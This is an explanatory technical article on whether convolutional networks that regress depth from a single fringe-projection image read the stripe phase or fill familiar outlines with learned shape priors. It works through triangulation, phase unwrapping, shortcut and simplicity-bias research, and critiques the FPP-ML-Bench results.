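# Shape-prior shortcuts in convolutional networks that estimate depth from images

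## How depth is measured from images, and what counts as a shortcut

Depth estimation means working out how far away the surface at each pixel of an image is. Instruments that measure depth use some feature of the image that changes with distance in a known way, such as the displacement of a point between two camera views, the amount of blur, or the bending of a striped pattern projected onto the scene. A neural network trained on images paired with correct depth maps may learn to use this physical signal. It may also learn what surfaces usually look like (a shape prior), and score well by finding a familiar outline and filling it with a familiar surface. A network that does this instead of using the physical signal has learned a shape-prior shortcut.

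*Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on pictures of objects under striped light, 1.5 to 2.1 m from a virtual camera. When the network was given one such picture of a simulated power drill, its depth map was off by an average of 12.21 mm across the drill's surface. That error seems small for the distance, but it could result from either of two methods. The network could measure how the stripes shift where the surface comes forward or falls back, and convert those shifts into depth. Or it could find the drill's outline and fill it with the kind of rounded surface that similar outlines enclosed in the training data, using the stripes for little more than lighting.

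### Triangulation and the stripes

Most optical depth measurement rests on triangulation. Two cameras side by side see the same point at slightly different positions in their images, and the difference (the disparity) shrinks as the point moves away. For two identical cameras pointing the same way,

Z = fb/d,

where Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and d the disparity in pixels. Take round numbers: a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 0.1 m apart. A disparity of 100 pixels then means a depth of 2.0 m, and a disparity of 125 pixels means 1.6 m. The formula is the easy part. The hard part is finding which pixel in one image shows the same point as a given pixel in the other, and a blank wall offers nothing to match.

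Fringe projection avoids this problem by replacing one camera with a projector. The projector covers the scene with stripes, so the light on each patch of surface carries information about which projector row it came from. Finding the projector row for a camera pixel gives the match, and the geometry is then the same as with two cameras. The classical method recovers the row in two stages and then triangulates.

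It starts with the phase, meaning the position of a pixel within one stripe. The projected brightness rises and falls as a cosine, and a camera pixel records

I = A + B cos(φ + δ),

where A is the average brightness at that point, B the contrast of the stripes there, φ the phase and δ a shift that the operator chooses. A single reading cannot separate A, B and φ, since dark paint and the dark part of a stripe can give the same value. The instrument therefore projects the pattern several times, moving it along by a known amount each time. Suppose a pixel reads 125, 50 and 125 under shifts of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The mean gives A = 100, and the general solution,

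φ = −arctan(Σ I sin δ / Σ I cos δ),

gives −arctan(−64.95/37.5), which is 60 degrees, with B = 50. Three shifts are the minimum. Extra ones average out noise, and Haroon and colleagues put the usual range at 4 to 18.

This phase is "wrapped": it starts again with every stripe, so a pixel at 60 degrees in one stripe looks exactly like a pixel at 60 degrees in the next. The instrument still needs the fringe order k, the whole number that identifies the stripe. The absolute phase is then

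Φ = φ + 2πk.

A common way to get k is to project an additional set of black-and-white patterns, called a Gray code, that gives each stripe its own sequence of light and dark. The 2025 review *Fringe-Based Structured-Light 3D Reconstruction* explains that such codes determine the order at each pixel separately, without assuming that neighbouring pixels belong to one continuous surface. Seven patterns can label 128 stripes, which is more than enough for the set-up in *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (Haroon, Fleming and Li, 2026), where each stripe is 36 projector pixels wide and about 31 fit on the pattern's 1,140-pixel axis.

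With those dimensions the example runs through to a depth. The projector row is 36 × Φ/2π. If the code gives k = 14 for the pixel above, the row is 36 × (14 + 60/360) = 510. Let the camera pixel sit in row 610, and keep the simplified geometry of two identical, aligned devices: the disparity is 100 pixels and the depth 2.0 m. Now vary the two ingredients. An error of one degree in the phase moves the row by a tenth of a pixel and the depth by about 2 mm. Reading k as 13 instead of 14 moves the row by 36 pixels and puts the point at 1.47 m, more than half a metre off, with the phase measured perfectly. So the fine detail of the surface comes from the phase, while the fringe order decides whether the answer is in the right place at all. (Real instruments intersect a camera ray with the projector's light using calibrated models of both devices, but the division of labour is the same.)

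The full procedure is very accurate. In *VIRTUS-FPP*, Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues (2025) built the simulated instrument that produced the drill picture, which uses 18 phase shifts and 7 code patterns for each stripe direction. They scanned a virtual sphere of 100 mm radius and recovered a radius of 99.339 mm. They assumed a spherical shape only when scoring the result, by fitting a sphere to the finished points. The reconstruction treats each pixel separately and would work just as well on an object nobody had seen before. It needs 25 images per stripe direction, and nothing may move while they are taken.

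### Networks that go straight to depth

That is why researchers try to get depth from a single striped image. *Single-shot 3D shape reconstruction using deep convolutional neural networks* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is an early example that used a real projector and camera. They trained networks on 540 images of small plaster sculptures, using the classical method to produce the correct height maps, and presented it as an advantage that their approach needed no geometric information or triangulation. Training a network to output a depth value for every pixel directly from the image is called depth regression. The network receives pairs of images and depth maps, but no information about phase, fringe order or the projector's position, and training adjusts its parameters until its outputs come close to the maps.

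Convolutional networks pass small learned filters over the image in successive layers, so that later layers respond to larger patterns. The U-Net design recurs throughout this literature. One half of it shrinks the image to a coarse grid of features and the other half restores full resolution, with direct links between matching levels so that fine detail can bypass the coarse middle. In the drill experiment, the network went from 960 × 960 pixels down to a 60 × 60 grid and back. Such a network has what it needs for either strategy, because the coarse levels take in enough of the scene to pick out a drill-shaped region and the links carry the stripes through at full sharpness.

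The usual score is the object MAE, the mean absolute depth error over the object's pixels. Including the background can make the error look much smaller. In *Comprehensive Machine Learning Benchmarking for Fringe Projection Profilometry with Photorealistic Synthetic Data*, Lakshman, Haroon and Li (2026) found that background fills 60 to 90% of a typical image, and one of their networks had an average error of 35.20 mm over all pixels but 148.07 mm on the objects. Before scoring the drill, they rescaled the network's output using the drill's true nearest and farthest depths, which supplied the distance and overall depth range. The 12.21 mm error therefore measures how well the network recovered the surface relief, which a shape prior is good at guessing.

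### Shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues define them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of the problem, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind very well, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and category, because it had learned to classify the objects by position alone.

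At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, however many pictures are used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguish an i.i.d. test, whose examples come from the same distribution as the training data, from an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ from it systematically. Randomising the size of the objects, for example, would reveal whether a network was counting white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues also ask that an out-of-distribution test have a well-defined correct answer. A network trained on photographs will produce some output for white noise, but no output would be correct.

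Most single-image depth results are i.i.d. results, meaning the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, and that limits what they can establish. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a U-Net on scenes with several separate objects, compared its output with the true shapes by eye, and concluded that it had overcome the ambiguity of the phase from one fringe image. Separate objects are a demanding case because, without a code, the fringe order of isolated surfaces is ambiguous and the depth difference between them cannot be recovered (*A Flexible Fringe Projection Vision System with Extended Mathematical Model*, 2016). So if the U-Net placed the objects correctly, it had some cue to the fringe order. That cue may have been the stripes, but it may equally have been the objects' outlines or their positions in a scene whose layout the network had seen hundreds of times,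 and the comparison doesn't show which.

Fringe projection has an advantage over object recognition because its intended rule is the short calculation above. Geirhos and colleagues remark that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to write down, and that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". With fringe projection, a researcher can change the stripes by a chosen amount and compute exactly how far the depth should move.

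The star-and-moon experiment carries another lesson, in a footnote. The network that fell for position was fully connected, with every pixel feeding every unit of the next layer, and the authors note that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, by design. Architecture helps to decide which shortcuts are on offer. (Terminology in this field is loose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour" all circulate without formal definitions, and builds its own on the description by Geirhos and colleagues.)

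### Using a prior, and substituting it for the signal

A method can use a shape prior without taking a shortcut. Classical fringe projection sometimes does this. Instead of projecting a code, an instrument can follow the wrapped phase across the image and add a full turn wherever the phase jumps from the end of one stripe to the start of the next. This works only if the surface is continuous, which is a prior about shape. But the prior supplies only the missing whole number of turns, and the phase still determines the relief.

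A well-behaved prior should influence a depth estimate more when the image signal is weaker. Suppose that experience with similar objects puts a point at 1,700 mm, give or take 20 mm, while the stripes put it at 1,720 mm, give or take 5 mm. If both errors are roughly Gaussian, the best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its squared uncertainty. The stripes get 94% of the weight, and the estimate is about 1,719 mm. If poor contrast widens the uncertainty of the stripes to 40 mm, their weight drops to 20% and the estimate falls to 1,704 mm.

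Substitution occurs when a network gives the stripes almost no weight even when they are sharp. Geirhos and colleagues call the general failure excessive invariance, in which the output stays the same despite a change that ought to alter it. They add that ignoring evidence is often desirable, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. The fault lies in ignoring evidence that should affect the output, which for a depth-measuring network includes the phase of the stripes.

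Overfitting is a different failure, and ordinary testing can detect it. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over even to new examples of the same kind, so its error is higher on held-out data. The U-Net of Nguyen and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of 0.71 mm on its training images and 1.62 mm on its test images, and such a gap is the usual sign of overfitting. A shape-prior shortcut may produce no gap, because the training and test bottles have similar outlines and surfaces. A network that relies on these similarities can therefore have a low error on held-out images without measuring depth.

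Making the signal disagree with the prior shows whether an estimator uses the prior alongside the signal or substitutes it for the signal. One test keeps the object's outline fixed and alters the stripes so that the correct depth moves by 20 mm. In the example above, the output of an estimator that combines the two sources properly would move by about 19 mm with sharp stripes and 4 mm with poor ones, while the output of one that had substituted the prior would not move at all. A second test keeps the stripes valid and removes the familiar shape. An estimator that reads the stripes should lose little accuracy, while one that fills in outlines no longer has a familiar outline to use. Both tests need clean stripes, because with a bad enough signal the sensible estimator and the shortcut behave alike. A real network may follow the phase in some regions and fill in others, so it is better to treat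 the result as a measure of how heavily the network relies on each source than as a yes-or-no answer.

A rule is a shortcut only if the intended rule would have worked on the same input. The classical pipeline succeeds because it uses many images, whereas the network that measured the drill had only one, and a single image does not determine the fringe order. When the input does not contain the answer, a network has to rely partly on priors, so it takes a shortcut only if it discards depth information that the image does contain.

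## Why one image leaves depth undetermined, and what training puts in its place

In Proposition 1 of their diagnosis paper, Haroon and colleagues give a short formal proof of the fringe-order ambiguity, which is that one image does not determine depth unless the fringe order is known "or otherwise constrained". The proof is sound, but the claims they base on it go beyond what it proves.

### One brightness, many depths

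Suppose the surface at a camera pixel moves to a depth where the absolute phase Φ changes by exactly 2πm, for some nonzero integer m. The recorded brightness depends on Φ through a cosine, which repeats every 2π, so the pixel records the same value if the average brightness A and the stripe contrast B stay the same. But the projector row shifts by mP pixels, where P is the stripe width in projector pixels, so triangulation gives a different depth. With the 36-pixel stripes of the worked example, orders 13, 14 and 15 put the point at 1.47 m, 2.00 m and 3.13 m, and all three depths produce the same brightness.

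Different depths can give the same image, so the map from depth to image is non-injective, meaning that two inputs can share an output. It therefore has no unique inverse for a network to learn. Haroon and colleagues reverse the direction when they conclude that the map from image to depth is non-injective. A non-injective map from image to depth would be harmless, and every depth sensor should have one, because the same surface painted light or dark gives two images but should give one depth.

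Depth at a single pixel is more ambiguous than the proposition suggests, because one reading doesn't determine the phase either. Even if A = 100 and B = 50 are known, a reading of 125 fits a phase of 60 or 300 degrees equally well. A network can resolve this by using nearby pixels. Those a few rows up or down show whether the brightness is rising or falling, and the nearest crest and trough give A and B. The proof, however, considers only one pixel.

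### The cost of the wrong stripe

Differentiating Z = fb/d gives dZ/dd = −fb/d². Substituting d = fb/Z turns this into

|ΔZ| ≈ (Z²/fb) |Δd|.

A fringe order that is wrong by m shifts the match by an amount proportional to mP, so the depth error grows as Z²|mP|/(fb). Keep the example's focal length (2,000 pixels) and spacing (0.1 m), and let one stripe correspond to 4 pixels of disparity. Picking the neighbouring stripe then costs 5 mm at 0.5 m, 20 mm at 1 m and 80 mm at 2 m. Four times the distance gives 16 times the error. The last figure is about the right size for the simulated benchmark, since in their follow-up paper Haroon and colleagues put an error of one period at 50 to 100 mm. (The formula is an approximation for shifts that are small beside the disparity. With the 36-pixel stripes above it gives 720 mm in either direction, while the exact errors are about 530 mm on the near side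 and 1,125 mm on the far side.)

Haroon and colleagues use this law to explain why learning depth from one image becomes "increasingly ill-posed" beyond about a metre, but the law supports a weaker claim. The formula has no threshold at one metre, and the factor Z²/(fb) multiplies every matching error, so a one-degree phase error also produces a depth error 16 times as large at 2 m as at 0.5 m. The candidate depths spread apart by the same factor. In the example, a space 80 mm deep holds about 16 candidates at 0.5 m and roughly one at 2 m. At greater distances, a wrong order therefore causes a larger depth error, but there are fewer wrong orders within a space of given depth. The weaker signal at long range, which the same paper mentions, is a better reason to expect trouble there. As distance grows, the pattern spreads, the stripes lose contrast, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls with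 the square of the distance.

### What the rest of the image adds

The network in the drill experiment received 960 × 960 pixels at once, which leaves far fewer possible depth maps than a pixel-by-pixel reading of the proof would suggest. Some ambiguity remains, because moving a whole object back by one fringe order leaves the phase of every pixel on it unchanged.

Continuity removes most of the ambiguity, because knowing the order at one pixel of an unbroken surface determines it at all the others on that surface. One whole number remains unknown for each separate surface, whereas the proof leaves one for each pixel.

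Objects in the benchmark stand between 1.5 and 2.1 m from the camera, which further narrows the number of candidates to between 6 and 12, at 50 to 100 mm per order. Wider stripes could reduce this to one but would make the depth less precise. A phase error of one degree changes the depth by about 0.2 mm when a stripe spans 75 mm of depth, and by 1.7 mm when it spans the full 600 mm.

Then there is the background, a matte plane under the same stripes. Where an object touches the plane, one can follow the stripes from one surface to the other. Where there is a gap in depth, the offset between the two sets of stripes gives the gap only up to whole periods. Haroon and colleagues found that blacking out the background stripes made the error much worse, and their own explanation is that these stripes act as a phase reference that helps to resolve the ambiguity. That sits awkwardly with their claim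 that the image simply lacks the information. (A real scene would often supply another cue. An object in front of a wall blocks part of the projector's light, and the width of the resulting shadow depends on the gap. The simulation has shadows disabled, to keep the fringe patterns clean.)

A second camera adds a much stronger constraint. For each possible order, the instrument can compute a candidate point in space, find where it would appear in the second camera, and check whether the wrapped phase there matches. With dense stripes and some noise, a wrong candidate may match better than the right one. In *Deep-learning-enabled geometric constraints and phase unwrapping for single-shot absolute 3D shape measurement*, Qian, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained networks to resolve this ambiguity, using a real instrument that projected a single pattern of 48 stripes. One network estimated the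 wrapped phase in each view. Another took both views, together with stored images and the known fringe orders of a flat reference plane, and output the fringe order at each pixel. After training on 800 scenes, the system measured the radii of two 25.4 mm spheres, and the distance between their centres, to within 0.07 mm. The reference plane alone was much less useful because it resolved the order only within half a stripe either side of the plane.

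Qian and colleagues also tested their method on two flat plates, placed at different depths so that the step between them hid whole stripes and the pattern looked continuous across the edge. The network got the fringe order wrong, and they conclude that no learning method could resolve such a case without further information, such as stripes of another width. This is the ambiguity of Proposition 1 at the scale of a whole scene, and it arises at jumps in depth. Single-camera methods seem to have a similar limit, since the networks Haroon and colleagues trained to predict the fringe order succeeded only on smooth shapes.

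### What the loss does with an ambiguous pixel

Suppose that two depths remain possible after all these constraints, 1.60 m with probability 0.7 and 1.68 m with probability 0.3. Training pushes the output z towards whatever value gives the lowest average penalty. With squared error the average penalty is

0.7(z − 1.60)² + 0.3(z − 1.68)²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives z = 0.7 × 1.60 + 0.3 × 1.68 = 1.624 m. This is the conditional mean, and there is no surface at that depth.

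With absolute error, the best z is the median, where the true depth is equally likely to lie above or below. Raising z slightly increases the penalty when the true depth is below z and reduces it when the true depth is above. Here the median is 1.60 m, which gives an average error of 24 mm, compared with 33.6 mm for an output of 1.624 m. Haroon and colleagues mention only "an averaged or biased depth estimate" under such losses. More precisely, squared error produces surfaces between the real candidates, while absolute error picks a real candidate that is wrong in 30% of such cases, and the output doesn't show which ones.

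Both depths produce the same stripes, so the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 reflect how often each depth occurred in otherwise similar training scenes. If drill-shaped outlines nearly always stood at 1.60 m in the training set, the first probability approaches 1, and either loss leads the network to predict 1.60 m. The image offers no better source for the missing whole number, so using the outline this way is not a shortcut.

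The phase is still useful. If a small dent pushes the surface back by 2 mm, the phase changes and both candidate depths increase, the nearer by 2 mm and the farther by about 2.2 mm. The median therefore moves by 2 mm and the mean by about 2.1 mm, provided the probabilities stay the same across the surface. So an estimator that cannot determine the fringe order would put the surface in the wrong place but still get its relief nearly right. Under either loss, using the phase and guessing the order works better than filling an outline with a smooth template. Proposition 1 can explain why a network relies on outlines to place a surface, but not why it would rely on them for the relief. The ambiguity therefore permits a shortcut but does not show that a network has taken one.

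The training target probably contributes. Haroon and colleagues got their best results by training on depth maps rescaled, as for the drill, so that the object's nearest point is 0 and its farthest is 1. Pushing a whole object back by one fringe order hardly changes the rescaled map, so the missing whole number is mostly irrelevant, and the image of a smooth bottle contains nearly everything the network needs.

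But rescaling also makes the output depend less directly on the stripes. A 10 mm step becomes 0.25 on an object 40 mm deep and 0.06 on an object 160 mm deep, though the stripes shift by the same amount at a given distance. A network that uses the phase would have to work out the whole object's depth range before it could scale any part of it, whereas the typical profile for a given outline keeps its shape after rescaling. The rescaling does separate shape from absolute scale, as Haroon and colleagues say, but it also seems likely to make the shape prior a better predictor.

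### Why the outline comes first

When several rules would fit the training data, gradient-based training tends to favour the simpler ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by joining pairs of images: a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half was enough to classify every example, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digits, and swapping the photographs did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and qualifies the result. It treats the top-ranked components in its spectral analysis as the important features, and on that basis finds that networks generally do learn features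 of the photographs too, so an easy feature can dominate the output without being the only thing the network has learned.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Making a feature larger or stronger raises its availability, and applying extra nonlinear transformations to it lowers it. The researchers generated artificial data with two such features and compared each network's reliance on them with that of the statistically optimal classifier. Networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and even when it was less predictive if the gap in availability was large enough. Linear networks showed almost no such bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear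 units was enough to produce it. In an image version of the experiment, the colours of a circle and a square indicated the class, and a standard convolutional classifier relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

In a mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's strength in the input and μ measures how far apart it puts the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network therefore becomes more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong as the other.

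Applying this to fringe images takes some care, because the stripes cover the whole picture at high contrast. As a pattern they could hardly be more available. What carries the depth is their displacement, though, and getting from displacement to depth takes a chain of nonlinear steps. An outline leads to a passable rounded surface in fewer. The U-Net's coarse levels may add to the difference. If about 31 stripes fill the 960 rows of the image, each covers only about two cells of the 60 × 60 grid, which is barely enough to represent it as a stripe, while the outline of a drill is still easy to make out. (This is only a handicap, since the network can encode phase in its feature channels or pass it through the direct links.)

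Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks learn slowly varying functions sooner than quickly varying ones. This bias concerns response frequency, meaning how fast the output changes as the input changes. *Frequency Principle* (2019) distinguishes response frequency from image frequency, meaning how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The bias therefore doesn't imply that networks learn coarse image features before fine ones. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that which image frequencies a network learns first depends on the dataset. In most real datasets these are probably the low frequencies, since they dominate the statistics. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, likewise found that the bias in image classifiers is sensitive to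 the low frequencies common in natural images. A fringe image has much of its contrast at the frequency of the stripes, so a network trained on fringe images may not learn low image frequencies first.

The response-frequency version does apply here. A rule that ignores the stripes gives the same output however they shift, and a constant output has the lowest possible response frequency. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), when a network trains on squared error, the low-frequency part of its error shrinks much faster than the high-frequency part, and a noticeable high-frequency error can remain after the loss has levelled off. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a fringe network has learned all it can from the phase. The effect is milder in networks that, like the fringe U-Net, are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

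The closest recent parallel comes from images that are best classified by their fine, repeated detail, such as tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on such images and found that most of their accuracy came from a few of the lowest image frequencies, which carry things like shading and camera effects. When the researchers removed those frequencies and retrained, accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. The networks had underused the fine detail, although it was the better predictor. The result held for several architectures, and lower image resolution made the problem worse. Filtering the smooth shading out of fringe images and retraining would be an easy way to look for the same problem in networks trained on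 them.

Simplicity bias is not always a defect. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work linking it to good generalisation, and sets out to distinguish its role across types of image task. Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification, so applying it to depth regression is an inference. Geirhos and colleagues suggest a more direct check, testing how well a model performs when it cannot use the intended feature. For fringe projection, this could mean training a network on bare silhouettes. If its error on the drill came close to the original network's 12.21 mm, that original score would not be evidence that the network used the stripes.

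### Whether more data would help

Data can affect which function a network learns, even if it doesn't change the set of functions that training searches. That set already contains functions that read the phase, as Haroon and colleagues show in their follow-up paper by training the same U-Net backbone to output it. They had concluded from their earlier analysis that more data and larger networks will not remove the shortcut, because neither changes the set, but this doesn't follow.

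Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of how this happens. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule p has a total cost of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples and D(p) the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With little data the first term dominates, and the simple rule wins. As N grows, the more accurate rule eventually pays for its complexity. Say a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a rule based on the real signal takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The second rule becomes cheaper at 4,000/0.4 = 10,000 examples. More varied training conditions bring that point forward, because they make the shortcut less accurate.

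The theory also predicts that, with still more data, a learner may pick up complicated cues that are specific to the training environments and fail elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on handwritten digits with an added colour (an easy but unreliable cue) and an added watermark (a complicated one). They report that networks switched between features in the predicted order.

The fringe network was trained on 240 images, showing 40 objects from six sides each. On this account, a set that small could favour outlines even if reading the phase would have been more accurate. The case against larger networks is somewhat stronger, since Hermann and colleagues found that adding layers increased the bias towards available features. More data cannot supply a fringe order that the image does not contain, as with the two plates of Qian and colleagues. But an image of a continuous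 surface does contain the phase, and reading it would lower the error. 240 images are too few to determine whether more varied data would get a network to read it.

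## What a depth-regressing network achieves on fringe images

The 240 training images come from *FPP-ML-Bench*, a public collection of simulated scans that Lakshman and colleagues made with the virtual instrument. The collection covers 50 household and industrial objects, each seen from six sides. For every view, the instrument records 52 images: 18 shifted stripe patterns in each of two orientations, 14 code patterns, one black image and one white one. The 52 images of a view share one depth map, so the collection has 15,600 images but only 300 depth maps. In most experiments, the network receives only the first image with horizontal stripes.

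The depth maps come from running the classical method on the simulated images. The collection's documentation describes them as perfect, which is a slight overstatement, but their error on the test sphere is less than a millimetre, which is negligible compared with the errors below.

Forty objects are used for training, five for validation and five for testing, so no test object appears in the training data. In their follow-up paper, Haroon and colleagues mention test views of a bottle, a spray can, a power drill, a stack of magazines and some wooden boards, which would be the whole test set. The thirty test views show only five shapes, so one awkward object can decide which of two networks looks better.

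All 50 objects have the same matte surface, so differences in paint don't affect brightness, which depends mostly on the light and the tilt of the surface. A network can therefore use shading as well as outlines and stripe displacement, though shading would be much less reliable on a printed label. A low error on this benchmark could come from any mixture of the three.

The table lists the main results. Lakshman and colleagues compared depth targets, background stripes and losses, and Haroon and colleagues added the extra training images and the TransUNet.

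| Design choice | Variant | Object MAE (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth target | Millimetres | 148.07 |
| | Metres | 82.49 |
| | Rescaled to 0–1 for each view | 16.20 |
| Background (rescaled target) | Stripes blacked out | 45.01 |
| Training images per view (rescaled target) | 18 with horizontal stripes | 12.87 |
| | 18 with vertical stripes | 12.36 |
| | 36 with stripes of both orientations | 15.33 |
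| | All 52 | 20.32 |
| Loss (rescaled target, one image) | Absolute error, all pixels | 19.34 |
| | Squared error, object pixels only | 18.83 |
| | Hybrid absolute error | 14.54 |
| Architecture (hybrid loss) | TransUNet | 18.81 |
| | ResUNet | 23.32 |
| | Pix2Pix | 27.73 |

### What the rescaled target leaves out

By far the largest change comes from rescaling the depth maps. For each view, the target becomes

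D_norm = (D − D_min)/(D_max − D_min),

where D_min and D_max are the nearest and farthest depths on the object. As with the drill, the researchers restore the true values, which the data set stores for every test view, before scoring. The same D_min goes into the prediction and the correct answer, so it cancels:

error = |predicted D_norm − true D_norm| × (D_max − D_min).

The depth range remains, but only as a multiplier that the network never has to estimate.

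So the errors of 148.07 and 16.20 mm come from different tasks, since only the network trained on millimetres also had to predict how far away the object was. Haroon and colleagues describe the drop as a 9.1-fold improvement, but they don't report the fairer comparison, which would rescale the millimetre-trained network's output with the same true values before scoring it.

The two unscaled versions also show how much the error depends on the training procedure. Switching the targets from millimetres to metres cut the error by 44%, although the images contained the same information. This is probably because the outputs start near zero and, with small training steps, take much longer to reach 1,500 than 1.5. The network trained on millimetres had barely learned the task. Its average error was about 150 mm, which is what it would get by answering 1.8 m every time if object depths were spread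 evenly between 1.5 and 2.1 m. On the magazine stack its error was 426.50 mm, more than that fixed answer could produce anywhere in the range, so it was probably treating part of the stack as background.

Background error fell from 19.41 to 0.92 mm, which Haroon and colleagues interpret as near-perfect background suppression, but most of the drop may come from a change of scale. An error of 1% of full scale is 20 mm when the scale runs to 2,000 mm, and 0.8 mm when it covers an 80 mm object.

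Every version of the target sets the background to zero, although the plane behind the object is a real surface with valid stripes on it. A network that converted phase to depth flawlessly at every pixel would therefore get the background wrong. To score well, a network has to find the object's outline, whether or not it also reads the stripes inside, so probes could find outlines in the activations of either kind of network. Rescaling also sets the nearest point of the object to zero, the same value as the background. For a flat surface facing the camera squarely, D_max equals D_min and the rescaling formula divides by zero, which complicates the flat-plane test.

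### How good is 14.54 mm?

Haroon and colleagues describe their best result as an error of 18% of an 80 mm object depth range. This can be compared with a network that ignores the image and gives every object pixel the same rescaled value. If the depths on an object are evenly spread over a range R, a guess in the middle is off by R/4 on average, which is 20 mm for an 80 mm range. The U-Net's error is only about a quarter lower than that.

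Depths on real surfaces are not evenly spread. On an upright cylinder seen from the front, most of the visible surface is close to the nearest line, and only the edges fall away steeply. Predicting the median depth everywhere on the cylinder gives an average error of about 17% of the depth range, or 13.7 mm for a range of 80 mm, which is slightly better than the trained network.

But the 80 mm figure is doubtful. The papers don't derive it, and the views they illustrate are much deeper. The bottle spans 216 mm (1561.1 to 1776.7 mm) and the wooden boards span 465 mm (1561 to 2026 mm). A shorter and apparently earlier version of the paper by Lakshman and colleagues compares errors with a "typical 80 mm depth range", yet its worst test views have root-mean-square errors between 102 and 124 mm. Errors that large in an 80 mm range would require outputs far outside the 0–1 scale, so those views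 were more likely deeper than 80 mm.

The bottle's depth range is 216 mm, so a constant guess would have an error of 54 mm if the surface were spread evenly over that range. The U-Net's error on the bottle was 21.65 mm, which is clearly better. The same network therefore looks useless or fairly competent depending on the depth range, which is reported only as typical. Oddly, two very different objects both begin at 1561 mm. If a stray pixel or something common to the scenes set that minimum, the objects themselves could be shallower than their recorded ranges, which would partly reconcile the figures. The stored depth maps are public, so a few lines of code could compute the error of a constant guess for each test view, and that would be the most useful number to add to these tables.

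The error also varies widely between views, which the average doesn't show. In the follow-up, Haroon and colleagues report a root-mean-square error for the U-Net baseline of 17.88 mm in the main comparison and 28.4 mm in the uncertainty analysis. One plausible reason for the difference is that the lower figure is an average of each view's error, while the higher one is calculated over the pixels of all views together, which gives more weight to a few large, badly reconstructed objects.

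### Blacking out the background

Lakshman and colleagues set every background pixel in the input to zero, retrained the U-Net and tested it on images treated the same way. Its object error rose from 16.20 to 45.01 mm, and with depths in metres it rose from 82.49 to 598.40 mm. If the network mostly recognised outlines, removing the stripes behind the object should have done little harm, because an object's outline is easy to see against a black background.

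Taken at face value, this is evidence against a pure outline-filling strategy, and it fits the paper's explanation that the background stripes act as a phase reference. But the background error also rose, from 0.92 to 12.16 mm, and a missing phase reference cannot explain that. In the altered images, a pixel is black exactly where the correct output is zero, so the network could have got the background right by copying the black region, but it did not.

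That suggests that training went badly. The U-Net uses instance normalisation, which adjusts each feature channel by its mean and spread over the whole image. Objects cover about 7% of the pixels in the test set, based on the pixel count in the follow-up paper, so blacking out the rest makes those statistics depend mostly on empty space and on the object's size. Replacing the background stripes with even grey light would remove the phase reference while changing the brightness much less. The experiment shows that the network does worse without background stripes, but not that it was using their phase.

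### Eighteen images with one answer

Haroon and colleagues also enlarged the training set from 240 images to 4,320 by pairing all 18 shifted images of each view with the same depth map and treating each pair as a separate training example. With horizontal stripes, the error fell from 16.20 to 12.87 mm, a 20.6% reduction. With vertical stripes, the error was 12.36 mm. They report this as a 23.7% reduction, but the baseline used one horizontal-stripe image per view, so the figure combines the effects of changing the stripe direction and adding images.

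A pixel records A + B cos(Φ + δ), where δ now varies from image to image and is not an input to the network, which makes absolute phase useless as a cue. The 18 shifts are 20 degrees apart, and one full period corresponds to 50 to 100 mm of depth here. A network that translated the phase at a pixel directly into depth would therefore change its answer by roughly 3 to 6 mm with each shift, while the correct answer stayed the same.

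Differences in phase survive. For two pixels in the same image,

(Φ₁ + δ) − (Φ₂ + δ) = Φ₁ − Φ₂,

so the unknown shift cancels. A network can still recover relief by following the stripes across a surface, or compare the stripes on the object with those on the plane behind it.

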